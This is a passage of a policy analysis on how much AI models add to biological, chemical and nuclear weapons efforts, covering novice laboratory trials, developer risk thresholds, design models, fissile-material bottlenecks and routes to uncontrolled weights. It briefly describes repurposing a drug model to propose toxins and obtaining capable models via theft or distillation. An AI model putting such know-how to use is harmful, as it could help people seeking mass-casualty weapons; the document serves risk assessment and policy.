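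Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at Scale AI, and colleagues compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of tasks done entirely on a computer, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. The participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet, including video sites, but no AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025. Both groups had four hours of training in how to use such models.

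The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests. Someone who holds a model's weights can also run it without these filters, so the trial is more relevant to weight controls than a test of ordinary accounts would be.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they liked, but nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

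Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to support any conclusion, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

Other results favored the AI group. Among participants with AI, 68.8 percent kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight reduction in success,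 but they estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85 percent.

The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but both groups did much worse. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks only about 36 percent of the time. So the main result doesn't show that the models gave no help. But the upper end of the pooled interval makes it unlikely that AI multiplies a novice's chances by a large factor, at least for mid-2025 models used in this way.

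Whether a factor of 1.4 matters depends on the chance it multiplies. For one group with a 1 in 10,000 chance, it changes little. Amodei's concern, though, is about how many people might try. If a thousand such groups tried (all of these figures are invented), the expected number of weapons would rise from 0.1 to 0.14. A government might reasonably care about that difference if each weapon could kill millions.

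Hong and colleagues also left out much of a real weapons effort. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and had participants do the tasks separately rather than carry one product through every step. These choices probably made success easier than it would be for a real group. Other limits made it harder, since participants had only eight weeks, could not work on the problem outside their four-hour sessions, and could not ask another person for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

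### Wrong advice

Many readers took the trial as proof that a lack of hands-on skill, rather than knowledge, holds novices back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, reopened the question by examining participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

They focused on the one core task that begins with a purely computational choice. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock and a suitable way of joining them, then join them by hand. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 made the correct product, so about four in five failed at the lab work.

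According to the notebooks, many participants requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, about twice what the original figures implied.

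Much of the failure began with bad information. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", which a beginner has little chance of noticing. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently generated incorrect sequences, and that participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were not right more often.

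The 41 percent figure is an upper limit, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and the other participants might have failed more often even with perfect advice. Even if all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, and they would still have had to produce the virus afterwards.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If so, the trial's estimate of uplift is probably too low for current models. Only a new trial could show by how much, because correct answers remove only one cause of failure and novices could still fail for other reasons.

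### What developers report of newer models

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models on the scale of the 2025 one. Time is a large part of the reason. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, the 2025 trial occupied four people full-time for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, no more than some of the leading written tests of biological skill. But developers release new models every few months, and Hong and colleagues published their results half a year after the last session.

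The newest human trial is much smaller and involved no laboratory work. Before releasing its model Beam, the American company Reflection had novices write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some with Beam and some with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements required for it to work in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small and that one participant's result was an outlier.

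That conclusion is stronger than such a trial can support. Comparing two models shows whether releasing one would add to the danger from the other, but it is much weaker evidence about whether either is more useful than a search engine. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Anthropic has reached a more worrying conclusion about its own strongest models. Its policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. CB-2 covers the help a model could give more expert teams with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

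Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That is essentially the concern behind the CB-1 threshold. A company that cannot rule this out has to act as if its model has met the threshold, even if it has not shown that the model does.

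In June 2026 Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, its safety report on the two models that the Commerce Department briefly placed under a license requirement that month. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both can be true, because a model can be of real use to a capable team without enabling a new class of weapon. The judgment therefore depends heavily on where the company sets the threshold.

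These are largely self-assessments, since Anthropic wrote the thresholds, chose the tests and judged the results. It has a commercial reason to find its models safe enough to sell, and perhaps some reason to present them as formidable. The statement about Mythos 5 is more credible because it is unwelcome, but it includes no figure like the 1.4 from the trial, so nobody outside the company can tell how large an effect "significantly" describes.

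Fully independent evidence may remain scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders of the 2025 trial, although the funders had no authority over its design. Britain has founded an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The lab will depend on companies whose models it has to judge, but it should be able to test them under conditions that the companies don't set alone.

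The trial and Anthropic's statement also concern different people. Hong and colleagues studied beginners, while Anthropic described groups with money and presumably some expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A team with a trained biologist would have caught some of the mistakes that misled the participants in Cambridge. So the small effect in the trial and the large one Anthropic describes could both be real.

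### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much a better model could help depends partly on whether producing a weapon requires tacit knowledge. This is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as the feel of a tool or a sense that a culture looks wrong.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biology depends on knowledge that is hard to write down. People learn laboratory work by apprenticeship, more as they would learn plumbing or surgery than mathematics. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to master a skill as basic as moving a small amount of liquid accurately. Written instructions have been available for decades, but they leave out what experienced people do without thinking. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar view of state weapons programs after collecting an oral history from people who worked in them. If they are right, a better model gives a novice better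 instructions but doesn't remove the main obstacle, which is a lack of hands-on experience.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue that analysts should stop presuming that tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons. They argue that what people call tacit knowledge is a bundle of separate abilities, and that a model can explain each of them once someone has identified it. A beginner may not be able to say why a step failed, but can describe or photograph the result and ask a model. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) describes their paper in detail.

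Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned what he needed largely from the internet. His notes show that he had to choose between alternatives and solve a series of unexpected problems, rather than just follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey judge that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses.

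Breivik's case shows that one determined person can acquire practical skill without a teacher. But it is a single success, and people who tried and gave up leave fewer records. It also comes from chemistry, where the material is not alive. Breivik had no AI model, so if the internet was enough for him, his case is evidence both that practical skill is a weak barrier and that a weapons seeker does not need AI to overcome it.

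The RAND paper's definition of tacit knowledge also poses a problem. It treats knowledge as no longer tacit once someone puts it into words, so the claim that a model can explain whatever people have put into words is true almost by definition. The disagreement is about what remains tacit after that, and how long a person needs to practice before the explanation is useful.

The trial partly supports both sides. Experts had expected the cell-growing task to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits Olvera's view that people learn physical work by watching but also suggests that a free video can replace some of the apprenticeship. The transcript analysis also supports the RAND side, because choosing the wrong materials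 is a mistake in explicit knowledge that a better model can correct.

Of the 29 people who had the right pieces and the right method, 17 still did not make the product, and hardly anyone finished all three core tasks. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, stresses in Hindustan Times that having the right genetic material is far from having a virus. Over the eight weeks, the people who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

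Repeating the trial with models that give correct advice would largely settle whether practical skill is the main barrier. If about 5 percent of novices still completed the core tasks, Olvera would be right that it is. If 20 or 30 percent did, bad advice would explain most of the apparent skill barrier. For now, the evidence suggests that the need for practical skill slows novices considerably but protects less than the headline result suggested.

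Automation could weaken the barrier even if novices' hands-on laboratory skills do not improve. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments that a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks then carried out. The experiments cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. Humans still chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the materials, and Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty doubts that laboratory work will ever become unnecessary. A weapons seeker who used such a service would also have to send the experiments to a company that could inspect them.

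The other way around the barrier is to hire people who already have the skill, which a state or a rich enough group can do. These groups would use a model more for help with the work than for training, so it hardly matters whether the model can describe hands-on technique, such as how to handle a pipette.

### Biological design models and the compute threshold

The evidence above concerns general-purpose language models. Developers train biological design models on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text, and these models produce new sequences or structures rather than advice. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria.

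The two kinds of model help with different problems. A language model can explain known work to someone who doesn't understand it, which may increase the number of people able to attempt a weapon. A design model does little for a person who cannot make what it designs. It could be more useful to a skilled team that wants something new, so it is mainly relevant to the danger behind CB-2. A language model might also help less specialized users run a design model and interpret its output. If so, testing each model separately would understate their combined risk.

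They also differ in how much computing power they need. General models have become more capable as developers trained them with more computation and data. In biology, a relatively lightweight model can design new viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. A design model can therefore be among the best of its kind while falling far below the 2025 rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

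A compute trigger therefore works tolerably for language models but badly for design models, because the size of a design model's training run is a very poor indicator of its danger. A language model's training compute is at least related to its ability to answer hard questions about biology, and the general trend from the mid-2025 models to those of 2026 fits that. The trigger still covers many models for reasons unrelated to biology, and it applies equally whether or not the developer removed dangerous material from the training data.

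A government could add a second, lower threshold for biological models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The hypothetical biological model described earlier, at 6 × 10²² operations, would still have fallen below the lower threshold. Lowering it further would cover more models, but it would also require university laboratories to get licenses for work on medicines and crops. A threshold based on what a model can do would target controls more precisely, if officials could agree on a test and keep it from becoming a guide to the most dangerous uses.

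No threshold would help with models that are already public. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that many biological AI tools are openly released. The usual exemption for published weights therefore covers them. To affect these models, a government would have to restrict publication, which is a much larger step than licensing exports and would mostly affect academic scientists.

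Some developers withhold parts of their biological tools to protect the tools' commercial value or to limit misuse. A license requirement could reinforce that choice, but its usefulness would depend on whether outsiders can reconstruct the missing parts. The institute has built a test of whether AI coding agents can rebuild a tool from limited public information, and it expects agents to get better at this. A weapons seeker with a sufficiently capable general model might then be able to rebuild a design model that was never exported. It could do this through a hosted account if the provider failed to recognize the purpose of the work.

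## How much AI models add to chemical and nuclear weapons efforts

Much of the equipment for a biological weapon is on sale, so a lack of know-how may be what stops a group from making one. The main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, which nobody sells openly. Chemical weapons fall in between, because governments control some of the ingredients but the basic chemistry has been public for decades. A model that gave equally good advice on all three would therefore change the chance of a group building each one by very different amounts.

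### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises uranium's share of the isotope uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in many centrifuges. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) calls producing this material the most difficult step in building nuclear weapons.

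Inspectors concentrate on the material for the same reason. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need large, visible plants, whereas a program can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. Design advice helps mainly at that later stage, which a program cannot complete without the material.

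A terrorist group has no realistic way to build an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal nuclear material or buy it from someone who had stolen it. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, held workshops on this danger with a Vienna research center. Its *Research Update* (2026) concludes that the main bottleneck is access to nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge. The experts thought AI might in theory help thieves piece together public information about a site, plan an attack or deceive the staff, but nobody at the workshops measured these effects. Such help would be just as useful against any other well-guarded site, so a test of a model's knowledge of nuclear physics would miss it.

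A short calculation shows what the bottleneck does and does not protect against. Let *m* be the chance that a weapons seeker gets enough fissile material, and *w* the chance that it can turn the material into a working weapon. Its overall chance is

*m* × *w*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model doubles *w*, the chance of building a working weapon once the material is in hand, from 30 to 60 percent. For a group with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the material, the overall chance of success rises from 3 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. For a state that already has the material, it rises from 30 to 60 percent. Both chances double, but only the state gains much. The difficulty of getting material therefore offers good protection against groups that lack it, but none against a government that already has it. A model that raised *m*, the chance of getting the material, by helping with theft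 or enrichment would be a greater concern than one that could explain how a bomb works.

### The Khan network

Stolen information has helped states produce fissile material before. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan stole knowledge of the Dutch centrifuge program for Pakistan while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He used the information he had collected to build a network of European suppliers. Albright and Hinderstein judge that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges or nuclear weapons without such help. Pakistan also received more than information, since China gave it a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs.

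Khan later used the network to sell nuclear technology to other governments. His first major customer was Iran, which received centrifuge drawings and sample machines in 1987. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that even help limited to drawings and a few components would have let Iran skip many difficult research steps. Iran has since developed at least ten centrifuge models, according to Daniel Salisbury's RUSI commentary *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023). North Korea is believed to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. A decade later, an American scientist visited a plant there that appeared to have about 2,000 centrifuges.

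Libya bought far more but achieved much less. The network agreed to supply a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, and provided training and a warhead design. In October 2003, American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced its program two months later. Much of the equipment had barely been unpacked. The warhead documents included nearly all the necessary drawings, but Libya told inspectors that it had taken no steps to use them. Crail reports in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that Libya had turned down an offer from Khan in 1984 because it felt it lacked the scientific and industrial capacity.

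Iran and Libya bought from the same seller, so the contrast between them suggests that the value of information depends heavily on the buyer's engineers and institutions. The comparison is imperfect because Iran had many more years to work on what it bought. Albright and Hinderstein think Libya could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by about 2010 if the network had survived.

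### How model weights compare with Khan's package

Of everything Khan's network held, its digital files most resemble model weights. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized encrypted computer files from the Tinners, a Swiss family that had worked with Khan. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, reports that the files contained warhead designs smaller and more sophisticated than the one found in Libya. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but the designs may already have reached other members of the network or its customers, according to Crail in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later wrote that the electronic form of the network's information was "enabling easier use and dissemination" (quoted in Gulf News, *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*). Stolen model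 weights would pose the same problem, because a government can destroy the copy it finds without learning how many others exist.

Model weights and Khan's files differ much more in their contents. Khan's centrifuge drawings described machines that Pakistan had built and run, and the warhead documents found in Libya went far beyond anything public. A general-purpose model learns mostly from public text and other data its developer can lawfully obtain, and its answers may be wrong. A strong enough model might work out some secret details, but its user would still have to test them by experiment. Khan's customers also got centrifuges, components and uranium gas, none of which a model can supply. Shipping those goods gave intelligence agencies a chance to intercept them, and a state that used a model to design its own plant would still have to buy materials and equipment.

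A model could be more useful than Khan's package in one respect, because it can answer questions and a drawing cannot. RUSI notes that networks like his have had trouble passing on the expertise needed to use the technology. Iran reported 13 meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, when its contacts with Khan's middleman included technical discussions. An engineer with a capable model could ask about a failed part the same day, without a middleman who might be an informer. If the model's advice were good enough, it would supply some of what Libya lacked, although it could not replace a competent research organization.

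### Whether states need the help

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that withholding technology can stop a determined state. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states can build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty is running a research and development program, which held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

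If Kemp is right, a model adds little to most states' chance of eventually succeeding, so controlling its weights would do little to reduce that chance. But his conclusion concerns whether states can succeed more than how quickly. Khan's drawings saved Iran research it might have completed alone, and a faster program leaves less time for inspectors to find it or for diplomats to negotiate.

Allison and Herzog expect AI to matter more, arguing that language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff a program needs, including in the design of enrichment plants. This could happen without any company intending it, because developers make their models good at mathematics, coding and science, which customers pay for, and the same abilities are useful in weapons work.

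Allison and Herzog compare a state's ability to hide a program, *P*, with other countries' ability to detect it, *D*. The difference, *P* − *D*, starts at 20 − 50 = −30, so the detectors are well ahead. In their simulations, the technologies that aid proliferators improve smoothly, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. They assumed the starting values, and they present the index as a way to organize the analysis rather than a forecast. The simulations can show how the detectors might lose their lead, but they are not evidence that AI has started to reduce it. Allison and Herzog attribute the past success of detection to the difficulty of acquiring fissile material and the visibility of large plants, neither of which depends on the quality of the advice a program receives.

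### Precursors, production and delivery

Chemical weapons have no single ingredient as hard to get as fissile material. Governments instead control precursors, the chemicals used to make the final agent. Members of the Australia Group license exports of the precursors on their shared list, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its member states to declare certain activities involving listed chemicals and to accept inspections. Many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so officials cannot simply ban them. A 2024 Department of Homeland Security report pointed to known limitations in American chemical security regulations, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

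*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, judges that making chemical warfare agents takes expertise, controlled precursors and specialized equipment far beyond the reach of most non-state actors. A model can supply part of the expertise and might help a buyer look for materials, but the buyer still needs a supplier willing to ship them. The review concludes that controls on the chemical supply chain remain crucial as knowledge becomes easier to get. It also warns that even a small reduction in the technical barriers could help malicious groups.

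Chemical weapons are in one way harder to produce than biological ones. Some pathogens spread from person to person after release, but a chemical agent harms only the people it reaches, so an attacker who wants more victims needs more of it. Making a large quantity without poisoning the workers is a different job from making a small laboratory sample. According to the Arms Control Association, terrorist groups have been satisfied with small quantities of chemical or biological agents, while states want industrial production. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, for example, made 3,000 tons of one chemical agent. Private groups can sometimes make small quantities, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did in the 1990s.

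Delivery is a separate obstacle here too, because the producer has to store, move and spread the agent so that enough of it reaches the intended victims. A mistake at this stage can waste all the earlier work.

### The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

In 2022 Fabio Urbina of the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and colleagues reported what is still the best-known demonstration of chemical risk from AI. They used the company's model for designing medicines to search for poisons instead. In under six hours it proposed some 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, explains that such a model normally loses points for molecules it predicts to be toxic, and that the researchers rewarded toxicity instead.

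The demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect a medical design tool toward harmful ends. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld operational detail. They did not make or test any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new structures was only a prediction. The demonstration also did not show whether a chemist could produce them, whether they would remain stable in storage or whether anyone could use them as weapons.

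Few groups lack ideas for toxic molecules. A terrorist group that could make a known agent would have little reason to look for a new one, and a group that could not would probably fail with a new one too. As NTIA observed in 2024, information about designing such weapons may not be the highest barrier to developing them. A new agent would appeal more to a state laboratory that wanted something missing from the official lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, but officials rely on the lists to decide which shipments to question and which plants to inspect.

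Like the biological design models, the company's tool was a small specialist model, and the compute threshold in the 2025 American rule would not have covered it.

More recent assessments extend the concern from design to production. In March 2026, an advisory group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, published *Artificial Intelligence*. The report finds that AI tools now speed up the search for workable ways to make a compound and can improve the conditions for making it. The advisers warn that misuse of these tools could lower the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. They are also watching automated laboratories, which could reduce the need for hands-on skill and change the signs inspectors use to recognize a weapons program. For now, such laboratories are mostly in advanced research settings.

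These are expert judgments about what could happen. Urbina and colleagues stopped at proposed molecules, and nobody seems to have published an experiment on the steps from there to a weapon. A direct test would mean making a chemical weapon. Researchers could instead ask novices to make harmless compounds that are similarly difficult, as the 2025 biology trial used safe substitutes for dangerous work.

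### What the public tests measure

Most public tests of chemical risk are written exams. One common test has 408 multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Reflection used the same test for Beam, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* states that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate the ability to develop or use a chemical weapon. Reflection's trial with novices covered only biology. In biology, models' high scores on written tests translated only weakly into better laboratory work by novices, so written chemistry tests probably overstate how much models help in practice. They could also understate the help to a trained chemist, who knows what to ask and can recognize a bad answer.

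AI developers often assess biological and chemical weapons risks together. osint4cbrne, in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a blog post on weapons monitoring, reports that OpenAI treats biological and chemical capability as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for its higher risk levels. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds also cover both. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, readers could not tell how much of that help concerned chemistry. The safety measures may be adequate for both, but a combined rating is poor evidence for claims about chemical weapons alone.

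No public measurement of nuclear uplift appears to exist. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models for sensitive nuclear information. It also reports that an October 2024 memorandum from President Biden asked several agencies, including the Energy Department, to run classified safety tests of AI. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes the risks "challenging for a private company acting alone" to evaluate. Anthropic says the NNSA had to keep some information classified even when the two jointly built a filter for nuclear conversations.

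Testers without a security clearance often can't tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, and testers with one usually can't publish what they found. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers who lack realistic information about threats also have trouble designing tests and setting thresholds. The lack of published results is therefore not evidence that models are safe or dangerous in this respect. If officials based a license requirement for model weights on tests of models' nuclear weapons knowledge, outsiders would have to take much of the evidence on trust.

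The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, reports that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI help as a credible concern. Nuclear terrorism is not on that list, which is consistent with the fissile-material argument, although experts can consider a danger credible without having measured it.

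### The order of the three weapon types

A lack of information probably limits biological weapons seekers most, chemical weapons seekers less and nuclear weapons seekers least. A biological group can buy much of what it needs and grow a small amount of material into more, so it is more likely to fail because it lacks know-how. A chemical group can find the basic chemistry in print, but it also needs restricted ingredients and enough product to do serious harm. Better advice would help it more with production than with getting the ingredients. A nuclear group without fissile material has almost no chance of building a weapon, even with excellent advice.

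The evidence for ranking nuclear weapons last is much stronger than the evidence for ranking biological weapons above chemical ones. Researchers have run a laboratory trial in biology but apparently not in chemistry. A model's advice might also be easier to apply in chemistry, because chemicals generally behave more predictably than living organisms. If a trial found that models helped novice chemists much more than novice biologists, governments would have reason to worry about chemical weapons as much as biological ones, or more.

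A state's main obstacle can change during a nuclear program. Albright notes that Iran and North Korea both struggled to build a nuclear warhead small enough for their missiles, and that the designs on the Tinners' computers would have fitted. A state that has the material but not a compact design may mainly lack information. A capable model could seriously help that state, though it would be nearly useless to a terrorist group with no uranium.

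## Substitutes for controlled weights and the delay a control buys

A weapons seeker that would benefit from a frontier model can use any model good enough for the task. It can get one in four ways without applying for an export license: download an open-weight model, steal a closed one, train its own, or train a model to imitate a closed one using the closed model's answers. A weight control delays the seeker only until the fastest of these works.

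### Who can take each route

Downloading an open model is the easiest substitute for controlled weights, since the file is free and nobody checks who takes it. License terms hardly matter to someone planning a mass killing, and they may not restrain governments either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms forbade.

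Running a large model is harder than downloading it. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A group can rent that many chips, but someone who wants to do all the work on a home computer has to use a much smaller model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year or less. So a secretive amateur may wait several months longer than a group willing to rent chips.

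Theft takes much more skill. In 2024 a RAND report on securing model weights, led by Sella Nevo, described five levels of security. The lowest can probably stop amateurs. The middle level is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the highest to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that protection against those states would take significantly more investment over several years. Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 was meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but it excluded state programs that specifically target the company. No leading developer seems to have claimed publicly since then that it could stop a determined operation by a major intelligence service.

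Theft is therefore mainly an option for a few states, and for them it could be the fastest. They might steal a model before its release, or one that its developer never intends to release. A state needs good hackers for this, but not an AI industry. Most terrorist groups would have to rely on a sympathetic state or on a leak. If a thief published the stolen weights, though, anyone could download them.

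Training a comparable model takes money, chips and experienced engineers, but less computing power than one might expect from the thresholds in the American and Chinese rules. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The model scored 148 on Epoch's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and used over ten times as much computation, by an estimate Epoch calls speculative. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data center may rent 750 H100 chips to Chinese companies. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could perform 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in a little over seven months. This calculation leaves out failed attempts, data collection and the salaries of skilled staff.

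A weapons seeker would have little reason to train its own model, because Kimi K2.5 is free. Training makes sense for a state that wants something better than the best free model, or for a group that wants the kind of small biological model that no published language model replaces. Chinese companies already train models near the frontier, so the Chinese government doesn't need American weights to have a capable model, although better weights might still help it.

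The fourth route is distillation, in which an imitator sends a closed model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Controls on weights do not affect this, since the imitator never obtains the weights. But the imitator needs many accounts, a model to train and the chips to train it on, so the method suits AI companies much better than terrorist groups. It matters to terrorist groups mostly because a company may publish the model it trained this way.

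Imitation may work less well in the most dangerous subjects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for the model's weakness in offensive cyber work. Distillation could have this effect if providers of closed models block many requests about attacks, leaving an imitator few good answers to learn from. If so, the same would apply to biology, and the safeguards on closed models would also hold back their open imitators. This is only a hypothesis, and a developer can also teach a model biology from published papers, without using a closed model.

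### How far open models trail

Whether a seeker can get comparable help from weights outside the control (the second premise) depends mainly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch estimates that they trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

To get this figure, Epoch combined the results of many tests into one score for each model. For each day in the period, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This method favors open models, because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the test results. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months.

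Even six months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The comparison also leaves out some of the best closed models, which their developers keep to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

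Government testers have found somewhat longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that model, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

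Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones only for offensive cyber work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so open models had become better at keeping up. AISI says that its results do not support conclusions about other capabilities, and it does not claim that open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

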